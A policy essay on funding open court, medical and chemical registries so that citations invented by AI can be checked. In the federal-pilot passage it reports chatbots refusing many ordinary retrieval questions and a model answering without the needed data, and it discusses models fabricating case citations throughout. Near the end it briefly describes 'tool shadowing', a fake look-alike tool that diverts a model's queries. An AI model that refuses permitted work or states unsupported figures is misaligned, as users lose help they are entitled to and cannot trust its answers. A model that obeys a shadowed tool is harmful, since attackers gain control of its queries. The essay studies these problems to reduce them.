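The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden, would end the charges for most people. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more open federal courts, lists its main provisions:

- The courts would have five years, or six if necessary, to replace PACER with a free system.
- Every public filing would get a permanent, predictable web address.
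- Every order and opinion would get a neutral citation.
- Anyone who now spends more than $25,000 a quarter would still pay a usage fee, and federal agencies would keep paying too.
- If that left a shortfall, the courts could charge large litigants higher filing fees.

Web addresses and neutral citations might help AI checkers more than free pages would, because they would give software a stable identifier for every federal decision without anyone's permission. But a neutral citation would replace page references only if judges also numbered their paragraphs.

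Supporters and the judiciary disagree about the cost. Fix the Court cites experts who think a new system could be built for $10 million to $20 million, a small fraction of what the judiciary plans to spend. That estimate seems optimistic for software that every federal court depends on. In a joint letter, Fix the Court (2026) and 23 other organisations, including Free Law Project, note that a Senate committee unanimously approved an earlier version of the bill, but Congress ran out of time. The new bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

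### Contracts in Canada and a licence in Britain

Liu and colleagues point out in their blog post that CanLII is free for people to read but doesn't allow automated agents, so open-source citation checkers can't use it.

CanLII sued the chatbot company Caseway, alleging that it had breached the CanLII website's terms of use and infringed copyright in the work that CanLII adds to judgments, such as editing and indexing. The contract claim looks stronger. In a 2004 case about photocopying in a law library, Canada's Supreme Court held that publishers own the copyright in their headnotes but not in a judge's reasons to which they have made only minor changes. CanLII and Caseway settled confidentially in March 2026, so no court decided how much of CanLII's work is protected by copyright.

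US courts have disagreed about whether a contract can protect text that copyright doesn't. One appeals court enforced a licence on a disc of telephone listings in 1996, although copyright doesn't protect telephone numbers. Another rejected a lyrics website's contract claim against Google in 2022 because it overlapped too much with copyright. In the European Union and Britain, a company can have a separate right in a database that took substantial investment to build, even if nobody owns the individual entries.

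Britain's National Archives is more permissive with case law. Its standard licence lets anyone copy and republish judgments, including for profit, but doesn't cover computational analysis, which roughly means using software to search judgments in bulk and extract or enrich what they contain. A developer who wants to do that has to apply for a second, free licence and explain the purpose and safeguards. A lawyer who looks up one citation doesn't need the second licence, but a service that checks every brief filed in London probably would.

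The application takes time and may discourage small developers. But it gives the developer written permission, which Caseway never had, and it lets the archive know who is using the records and set conditions. British legislation is simpler to reuse because its licence generally allows software to use it without an application.

### Medical codes and chemical records

Owners of medical and chemical registries usually combine copyright, contracts and charges to limit access. The table gives the usual terms. CPT is the American Medical Association's set of codes for what doctors do, such as 99213 for a routine office visit.

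| Registry | Terms and price | Free alternative | What the alternative lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Free under licence in member countries, including the US and the UK. Elsewhere most organisations pay a yearly fee based on the country's income | Global Patient Set, a list of codes and names | Most of the codes, and the hierarchy that relates them |
| CPT | A paid licence, roughly $20 a year per user in recent price lists, with further fees for software companies | ICD-10-PCS for hospital procedures; HCPCS Level II for supplies and some services | Codes for most of what doctors bill |
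| DrugBank | Free for approved non-commercial research; companies negotiate a price | DrugBank's open list of drug names and identifiers; openFDA | Structured data on interactions and drug targets |
| CAS Registry | Subscription at a negotiated price | CAS Common Chemistry; PubChem | Common Chemistry has about 500,000 of more than 200 million substances; CAS hasn't verified PubChem's CAS numbers |

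SNOMED CT is cheap or free for most hospitals in rich countries, but its licence is poorly suited to AI assistants. A company that includes the codes in a product must make sure its users are also licensed, and an assistant with users in 150 countries would have some in places where SNOMED CT isn't free.

A private association owns CPT, but federal rules require doctors to use it for insurance claims, much as building codes require builders to follow privately owned technical standards. An appeals court held in 1997 that the association kept its copyright despite that requirement, but also found that the association had misused the copyright by getting the government to promise not to use a competing system.

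DrugBank's terms matter most for drug interactions, where the Shanghai checker still made most of its errors and the free alternatives are weak. The US National Library of Medicine offered a free interaction lookup built partly on DrugBank's data until it closed the service in January 2024.

CAS allows a free website or product to include up to 10,000 of its numbers without a fee. That's enough for a school laboratory's inventory, but not for a general assistant. Chemists can also use the InChI, a free identifier that software calculates from a molecule's structure. It works less well for mixtures and materials without one definite structure, which can still have a CAS number.

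### Searching the documents or requesting a report

Thomson Reuters and Free Law Project released connectors for Claude on the same day in May 2026. Free Law Project's connector lets Claude itself search and read court opinions on CourtListener. Thomson Reuters' connector sends the question to the company's own AI system, CoCounsel, which does the research and returns a finished report.

Dingman told LawNext that this "seems to defeat the purpose of having an MCP server". He wants Claude to search Westlaw's documents directly, so that a lawyer can challenge an assumption halfway through or trace a whole line of cases. With a finished report, Claude sees only what CoCounsel included. Claude cannot search Westlaw for an important case that the report left out, and it can catch a misreading of a case only by getting the opinion from another source.

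The company had given its reasons before he criticised it. At the launch, its technology chief, Joel Hron, argued that general assistants are good for starting legal work, but that a professional system should check and complete it. CoCounsel draws on 1.9 billion documents and 1.4 billion signals from the KeyCite citator, and its reports link to each source. LawNext observed that Hron's argument conveniently makes Thomson Reuters' product the indispensable last step.

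The argument still has some merit, because a general assistant that searched Westlaw directly might ignore a warning that a case is no longer good law, while CoCounsel can apply the citator every time. There is probably also a commercial reason. If Claude could read everything in Westlaw, fewer lawyers would need CoCounsel, and it would be harder to stop software from copying the collection.

DingDuff's founders gave the same research assignment to several systems. Claude with DingDuff got a perfect score of 11 for legal accuracy, ahead of CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé. But the founders chose the assignment and graded the memos themselves, and the systems differ in their models as well as their access. A fair test, which only Thomson Reuters can arrange, would give one model the same questions twice, once with direct search of Westlaw and once with CoCounsel's reports.

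The connectors also differ in price. CourtListener's and DingDuff's are free. Dingman, who used to represent tenants and consumers on his own, says such work could never pay for a $500-a-month AI research subscription.

### The owners' case

Owners argue that reliable records cost money and that licences pay for them. ASTM reviews each standard every five years and puts it through several rounds of voting. Thomson Reuters pays editors to write headnotes and flag overruled cases. If competitors could copy this work freely, the owners might do less of it, and AI systems would eventually have worse records to consult. The UpCodes court accepted that the public could suffer if lost sales stopped ASTM from updating its standards.

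The incentive argument for licence fees is stronger for material the owner adds than for the law itself. Courts don't need fees as a reason to write judgments, because they have to decide cases anyway. Standards are a harder case because private experts write them and governments then make them binding. UpCodes gives the text away and charges for extra tools, including AI, but it doesn't pay to write the standards. Its business therefore doesn't show that ASTM could support itself the same way.

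Privacy is a better reason to limit bulk copying of court records. Filings contain medical histories, addresses and the names of victims. US court rules require lawyers to remove details such as Social Security numbers, but some make mistakes. In 2011 Timothy B. Lee, then at Princeton, searched 1.8 million PACER documents and found 194 in which black boxes drawn over text failed to hide it. At that rate, two billion documents would contain about 215,000 such failures.

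Free copies can also cause harm even when the redaction is correct. A Romanian website called Globe24h republished Canadian judgments, let search engines index them by people's names, and charged for quick removal. In 2017, a Canadian court ordered the site to take the judgments down. CanLII blocks search engines from indexing its judgments to prevent this kind of exposure, so money isn't the only reason it restricts software.

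A registry can protect privacy and still help to catch invented citations. A program can confirm that a case exists from its name, court, date and identifier alone, and the registry can replace the parties' names with initials where the law requires it. Checking whether the case supports an argument requires the full text, but the registry can supply one opinion at a time and limit the number of requests. It could license bulk copies to users who agree to delete a judgment when a court seals it. These measures would not stop a determined copier, but they would slow down a site like Globe24h and make it easier to trace.

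### Which barriers cause errors?

The best evidence that restricted access causes errors concerns legal identifiers and page numbers. In the Princeton test, models rejected or failed to confirm many genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. But licences explain only some of these gaps, as some opinions are missing because nobody has scanned them.

The price of legal research plausibly affects who makes errors, but nobody has measured the effect. Liu and colleagues write that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query, and people without lawyers are both the least able to pay and the most likely to file invented cases. But price can't explain why many lawyers with full access to Westlaw have filed them too.

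When Dingman gave a model only court opinions, the model found old cases about a repealed statute and treated the statute as current law. This supports giving software access to official legal codes, but it is one test question, reported by the maker of a product that supplies statutes.

The effects of the other barriers are still unsettled. No experiment compares the same model with and without PACER's paid documents, CPT, DrugBank's interaction data or the full CAS Registry. Fix the Court expects free court records to help language models, but says it is still studying the question. SNOMED's licence doesn't seem to be the main problem, since models chose many wrong codes even when software offered them real ones.

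A small extension of the Princeton test could measure the effect of a licence. Researchers could run the same agent on the same excerpts with Westlaw in place of CourtListener, and count how many of the 129 citations it still rejects or leaves unresolved. They would need the company's permission, because Westlaw's contracts restrict this kind of automated searching.

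## Should public registries be funded as AI safety infrastructure?

Governments and charities have budgets for making AI safer, and could spend some of that money on public registries. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. AI systems invent and misstate records, which harms people, including many who never used the AI.
2. Open, well-kept records reduce these errors or expose them.
3. Much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the records.
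4. Private buyers therefore pay for fewer open records than are worth having, so public or charitable money should fill the gap.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton come closest to arguing that public registries should be funded as AI safety infrastructure. They argue that a citation checker is limited by its access to records, however good its model is, and that opening all case law would save courts work. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, which would gain from any such funding, wants developers to build legal AI on public court records and test it against them. *AI Tools for NYC’s Democracy* (Hidalgo, 2026) presents a New York civic group's connectors to city and state data as a way to minimise hallucination.

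Others argue for open data in general. Hart (2026), in *The Fed's 35-year open data bet is a model for the AI era*, presents FRED, the free economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as a model for every agency that publishes data. The Princeton researchers and Hicks base their case mainly on courts and access to justice. Calling registries "AI safety infrastructure" goes further than these arguments and needs separate support.

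### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is well supported for the courts. When a lawyer doesn't check a citation, the other side's lawyers, a clerk or the judge has to check it. In other fields the harm is less certain. None of the drug experiments measured injuries to patients, and an invented reference in a paper may not mislead anyone.

Even modest harm can justify a small registry. If each court incident costs the judge and the other side $5,000 in wasted time, an extra $1 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 200 incidents. Charlotin's database grew by about 550 decisions in the six months to November 2026, or 1,100 a year, so 200 is a little under a fifth of the annual total. The share needed would be higher if foreign cases were excluded, since an American registry couldn't prevent them, and lower if incidents that no court wrote about were counted.

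The second premise combines two claims. The Princeton agent found every nonexistent citation in its test, which is good evidence that lookups expose invented cases. There is less evidence that access stops a model from inventing them.

*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, May 2026) describes a US government pilot run by fellows in a federal programme for early-career technologists. The fellows tested models on two federal datasets, CDC PLACES (local health estimates) and USAspending (grants and contracts). When asked for specific figures, the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were right 2.1 percent of the time on PLACES and never on USAspending. When the fellows pasted the right data into the prompt, ChatGPT read it correctly nearly every time. They then built a connector for each dataset and tested the connectors with Claude Sonnet 4. They report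 that the connectors raised accuracy from 18 to 95 percent.

The test was small, with six retrieval questions per dataset, and it concerned wrong figures rather than invented citations. But both datasets had been open for years, with free APIs, and the models still couldn't retrieve the right numbers. So besides opening a record, someone has to make it easy for software to find.

The third premise, the free-rider problem, clearly applies because a judge who uses CourtListener to catch a fake case saves time for everyone in the lawsuit.

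The fourth is the weakest as it stands. Companies already supply excellent legal records to people who can pay, so the shortage is of open records. Connectors may not need much subsidy either. Mendoza and colleagues found that outsiders had built connectors to Census data and USAspending without the agencies' involvement. A funder might pay for software that volunteers would have written anyway, while nobody scans the missing volumes.

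Mendoza and colleagues reply that outsiders don't know the data well enough. For most measures, PLACES publishes its estimates two years after the survey, so the 2024 release describes 2022. When asked about 2022, the models typically used the 2022 release and got the wrong number. The dataset's maintainers know about this lag, but the documentation doesn't make it clear. This is a reason to pay for their time, which is probably a better use of a grant than paying for the code.

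Even if all four premises hold, they only support public funding in general. A legislature could fund a public registry of case law from the courts' budget without mentioning AI, whereas a grant from an AI safety budget would take money from other safety work.

### Checking AI without the developer's permission

A second argument for funding is that an open registry lets outsiders check what AI systems have written, whether or not the developers cooperate. This holds even if connectors turn out to be useless.

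Zhao and colleagues carried out the Cornell-led audit of 111 million references using published papers and open bibliographic indexes, without needing anything from an AI company. Testing a company's product can be harder. In 2024 Thomson Reuters turned down requests from Stanford researchers to test Westlaw's AI research tool, and gave them access only after they had published results for another Thomson Reuters product.

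Shared benchmarks also depend on open records. If the answers come from a subscription database, researchers without a subscription can't confirm them. Hicks points out that legal benchmarks mostly cover federal courts because PACER collects federal filings in one place, even though state courts hear the vast majority of cases. Free Law Project plans to add dockets and filings from courts in five states. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use benchmarks like theirs to audit citation checkers before buying them.

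A known weakness of public tests is that developers can train on the answers. A registry that adds new judgments every week lets researchers avoid this by writing questions about decisions issued after a model's training ended, and anyone can look up the answers.

Outside checks have limits too. A count of errors in court filings doesn't show which model made them, or whether a person did.

### Truthfulness standards and resilience

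*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes institutions for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge particular statements afterwards. Under the suggested standard, AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

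Open registries would make that standard much easier to apply. An adjudicator deciding whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is a negligent falsehood must establish that the case doesn't exist and that the system could have found out. With a free, complete registry that accepts queries from software, the adjudicator can establish both. Without one, a developer can fairly say that the system had no way to check. The Ontario tribunal applied similar reasoning to people who can search CanLII.

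The standard is harder to apply to interpretations of a judgment, because competent lawyers may disagree about them. Registries would therefore support only the easiest part of the adjudicators' work, though software could do that part on a large scale.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a broader reason for funding in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour many defences against AI risks, of which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience here means the ability of institutions to notice and absorb harm that nobody prevented. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, presented resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later added that it matters for more diffuse risks too.

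Invented citations are a diffuse risk, and registries suit a resilience approach because they can be used to check text from any model, including one whose developer took no precautions. But even if resilience is neglected overall, a particular registry may not be. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, has more than 300 times Free Law Project's income, so the neglect argument is much stronger for a free citator than for PubMed.

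### Objections

Looking up cases in a public registry would not stop an AI system from helping to build weapons or escaping human control. For a funder concerned only with such catastrophes, an invented citation is mostly an ordinary product defect, and there are better uses for the money. The case for funding registries is better for a funder who also cares whether courts, doctors and scientists can rely on what they read. Institutions used to checking AI against outside records might also cope better with more serious deception later, but nobody has tested this.

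A model can also query a registry and still mislead. In the federal pilot, without connectors, ChatGPT refused to answer 22 percent of the retrieval questions and Gemini refused 80 percent. Claude, with connectors, refused only 3.4 percent, and Mendoza and colleagues found that it was more likely to attempt an answer even when the right tool or data wasn't available. Part of the drop may come from the change of model. Still, a user who sees a link to an official site has more reason to believe a wrong answer.

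Calculations based on official records can also be wrong. When a Canadian consultancy connected an assistant to government grant data, the obvious way of adding up the federal agreements gave a total that was off by about $300 billion, according to OXD Labs' *The questions we didn’t build a screen for*. A better registry can't prevent such mistakes, but it lets other people repeat the calculation and find them.

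AI companies have the money to fund public registries, but if they license private databases instead, they can reduce errors in their own products without making outside checks possible. A judge can't use a company's licence to check a brief, and neither can a rival's customers. A levy or a fee for heavy use avoids this problem if the records stay open to everyone else.

Better data can also make AI more capable in ways that a safety funder might regret. A program that can find any US judgment poses little danger by itself. Records of software flaws are riskier because attackers can use them to find flaws to exploit, as well as defenders to find flaws to repair. Chemical and genetic databases raise similar concerns. Most of these databases are already open, so correcting their records adds less capability than opening a closed one would. A funder can also pay for a service that confirms identifiers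 without funding bulk access to sensitive details.

Liu and colleagues cite the argument that cheaper legal drafting will have the side effect of increasing the number of court filings. If a connector halved the number of invented citations per brief but helped people file three times as many briefs, courts would receive 50 percent more invented citations.

The most serious objection is political control. Evans and colleagues warn that governments could capture the institutions that judge AI truthfulness, and that AI systems trained to repeat accepted views could make those views harder to correct. A government that runs the registry, the connector and the list of approved connectors would have a lot of influence over what AI systems report as fact.

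How much government control of a registry matters depends on the type of record. A judgment is the authority on what the court decided, and a statute is the authority on its own wording, so a model can quote them accurately without endorsing them. Drug labels and health statistics contain claims about the world, and the agency behind them may be wrong or under pressure. A model citing those records should name the agency and the date, and give any other available evidence. If safety money goes to a government registry, some of it should pay for a copy that the government doesn't control.

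### What governments have done

Official connectors are spreading, mostly for statistics and documents. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) has come closest to offering canonical legal records. According to Paubox, an email security company, GPO launched a connector in January 2026 to GovInfo, its collection of official federal publications. GovInfo includes the United States Code, so the connector could help with statutes. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes the connector as a public preview with basic search and retrieval, and gives no accuracy figures.

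The Census Bureau has also released a connector, though it doesn't yet cover all Census data. The St. Louis Fed's *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026) introduced one in October that can search for data, read the notes on methods, fetch figures, create download links and draw graphs. The St. Louis Fed promises that users can feel confident about where the data came from, but the assistant's answer can still be wrong if it chooses the wrong series or dates.

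France has an official, open-source connector to its national data portal, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Official data.gouv.fr MCP Server* lists a version that anyone can use without restrictions.

Federal guidance came before most of these tools. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce published advice on preparing open data for generative AI, and a federal committee on statistical methods later suggested that agencies explore MCP. Mendoza and colleagues want the government to create a central directory of official connectors, possibly on Data.gov, with each one tested for accuracy and security before it is listed. One reason is tool shadowing, in which an attacker gives a fake tool nearly the same name as a real one to divert the model's queries. They do not specify who would correct a connector's errors or how users would learn about them.

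A 2023 European Union regulation requires public bodies to release certain "high-value datasets" free of charge, in machine-readable formats and through APIs. These cover maps, the environment, weather, statistics, company registers and transport. The regulation was a large step for open data, but it doesn't cover judgments or drug labels, so it does little to prevent the errors that cause the most trouble in court or in a pharmacy.

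Britain's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto, to bring research programmes together and improve public services. In January 2025 the new government also accepted a recommendation to find at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers. Both plans are broader than keeping canonical records. A library of linked health or tax data could be very useful to scientists without helping anyone check citations.

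### Comparing the policy tools

| Tool | Cost | Who pays | Evidence that it reduces or exposes fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | About $1 million a year for a body the size of Free Law Project | Taxpayers or donors | Lookups expose invented cases, but nobody has measured what extra funding adds |
| Free federal court records | Up to $147 million a year in lost PACER fees, plus a new system | Taxpayers and the largest users | None directly, and opinions are already free on PACER |
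| Open-licence mandates | Little to administer, but owners lose sales | Owners, or taxpayers who compensate them | Missing page numbers and identifiers cause errors in checking |
| Charges on heavy commercial users | Raises money | AI companies and their customers | None |
| Procurement rules | The price of testing each product | Suppliers, who may pass it on | Suitable tests exist, but nobody has measured the effect of requiring them |
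| Duties to check citations | A few minutes a brief, or more if the registry has gaps | Lawyers, litigants, courts or AI companies | Existing duties haven't stopped the problem, but automatic lookups catch most invented cases |

Duties to check are the cheapest tool for a government, but the work they create depends on the registry's coverage. Suppose a court screens 5,000 briefs a year with 20 citations each. If the registry covers 99 percent of real cases, about 1,000 genuine citations will fail to match. At five minutes each, a clerk needs about 83 hours to clear them, compared with about 830 hours if coverage is 90 percent. Funding to fill gaps in the registry greatly reduces the burden of a duty to check, and the duty is hard to justify without that funding.

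In a blog post, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore screening documents at or before filing. They point to a tool that Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced to look for defects in default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant doesn't respond. They also want courts to tell people without lawyers about invented citations and give them easy ways to check the citations they use. New Jersey's December 2024 guide, for example, doesn't mention AI. Heavier penalties alone could make things worse for people without lawyers, who may stop using AI for legal help if they can't check its citations, while law firms keep using it.

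The same duty could fall on AI companies. Liu and colleagues propose that free chatbots check their own citations, and that a weak model either decline legal work or pass it to a stronger one. The check would then happen where most of the drafts begin, and the company would pay for it. But a law requiring this would be unfair to small developers if a competitor owned the only complete registry, so this approach also depends on open records.

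Charging heavy users is a popular idea, but it is awkward in practice because EU law generally lets public bodies recover only the extra cost of supplying data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes proposed in November 2025, would keep free access as the general rule but allow higher charges and special licence terms for very large enterprises. Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* quotes the reasoning for this exception, which is that a few companies have gained great economic power by accumulating data.

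COMMUNIA (2026), which campaigns for the public domain, objects that a public body can charge large companies without restricting its licences. This matters for AI checks because separate licence terms for different users would make it riskier for a small developer to combine records from several sources. Reda (2025), in *Non-CRA*, a post to a software mailing list, also pointed out that if everyone else gets the data under an open licence, a large company can copy it from one of them. A registry would do better to charge for fast, reliable service, as Wikimedia does, than for the records.

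Procurement rules need no new registry and, in many places, no new law. A court system buying a citation checker could require each supplier to run it on the same few hundred excerpts and report the errors it missed and the real citations it wrongly flagged. The court would have to add recent filings of its own, because suppliers can prepare for a published test, and Liu and colleagues caution that the errors they planted may not resemble real ones closely enough.

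### A test before and after a registry opens

A funder could make an evaluation a condition of the grant. Suppose a foundation pays a state to open all its judgments, with a connector and a bulk lookup. Before the opening, researchers would write several hundred drafting tasks in that state's law, including some on which no judgment exists. They would also save a copy of an open model, so that they can run exactly the same model later, and then run it three times:

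1. Before the opening, with web search.
2. After the opening, with web search.
3. After the opening, with web search and the connector.

Comparing the first two runs would measure the effect of putting the judgments on the open web, combined with any other changes in search results. Comparing the second and third would measure the effect of adding the connector. Graders who don't know which run produced a draft would count each kind of error separately. The tasks with no matching judgment would show whether the connector makes the model too willing to answer, as it may have done in the federal pilot.

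The researchers also need to look at real filings, because people may not use the connector. They would draw random samples of briefs from before and after the opening, both in the state and in a similar state that opened nothing. They need the second state for comparison because commercial models change all the time. If invented citations fell from 1 percent to 0.4 percent in the first state and from 1 percent to 0.8 percent in the second, only 0.4 percentage points of the fall could reasonably be credited to the opening.

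The researchers would need about 15,600 citations from each state in each period, or 780 briefs with 20 citations each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. They would need more if errors cluster in a few briefs, as they probably do. Software can do the first pass, but it must use the same complete database throughout, such as Westlaw. If the researchers checked against the newly opened registry, real cases that used to be missing would start to match, and the number of citations that appear invented would fall even if lawyers and their chatbots hadn't changed.

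The evaluation should also measure clerks' time. The researchers could give clerks the same briefs with and without the new lookup and record how long they take, how many errors they miss and how many real citations they wrongly question. The funder should decide in advance how each result would affect the grant. If the connector did no better than web search but clerks worked twice as fast with the lookup, the money should go to coverage and bulk lookups for the courts, and AI companies could pay for their own connectors.
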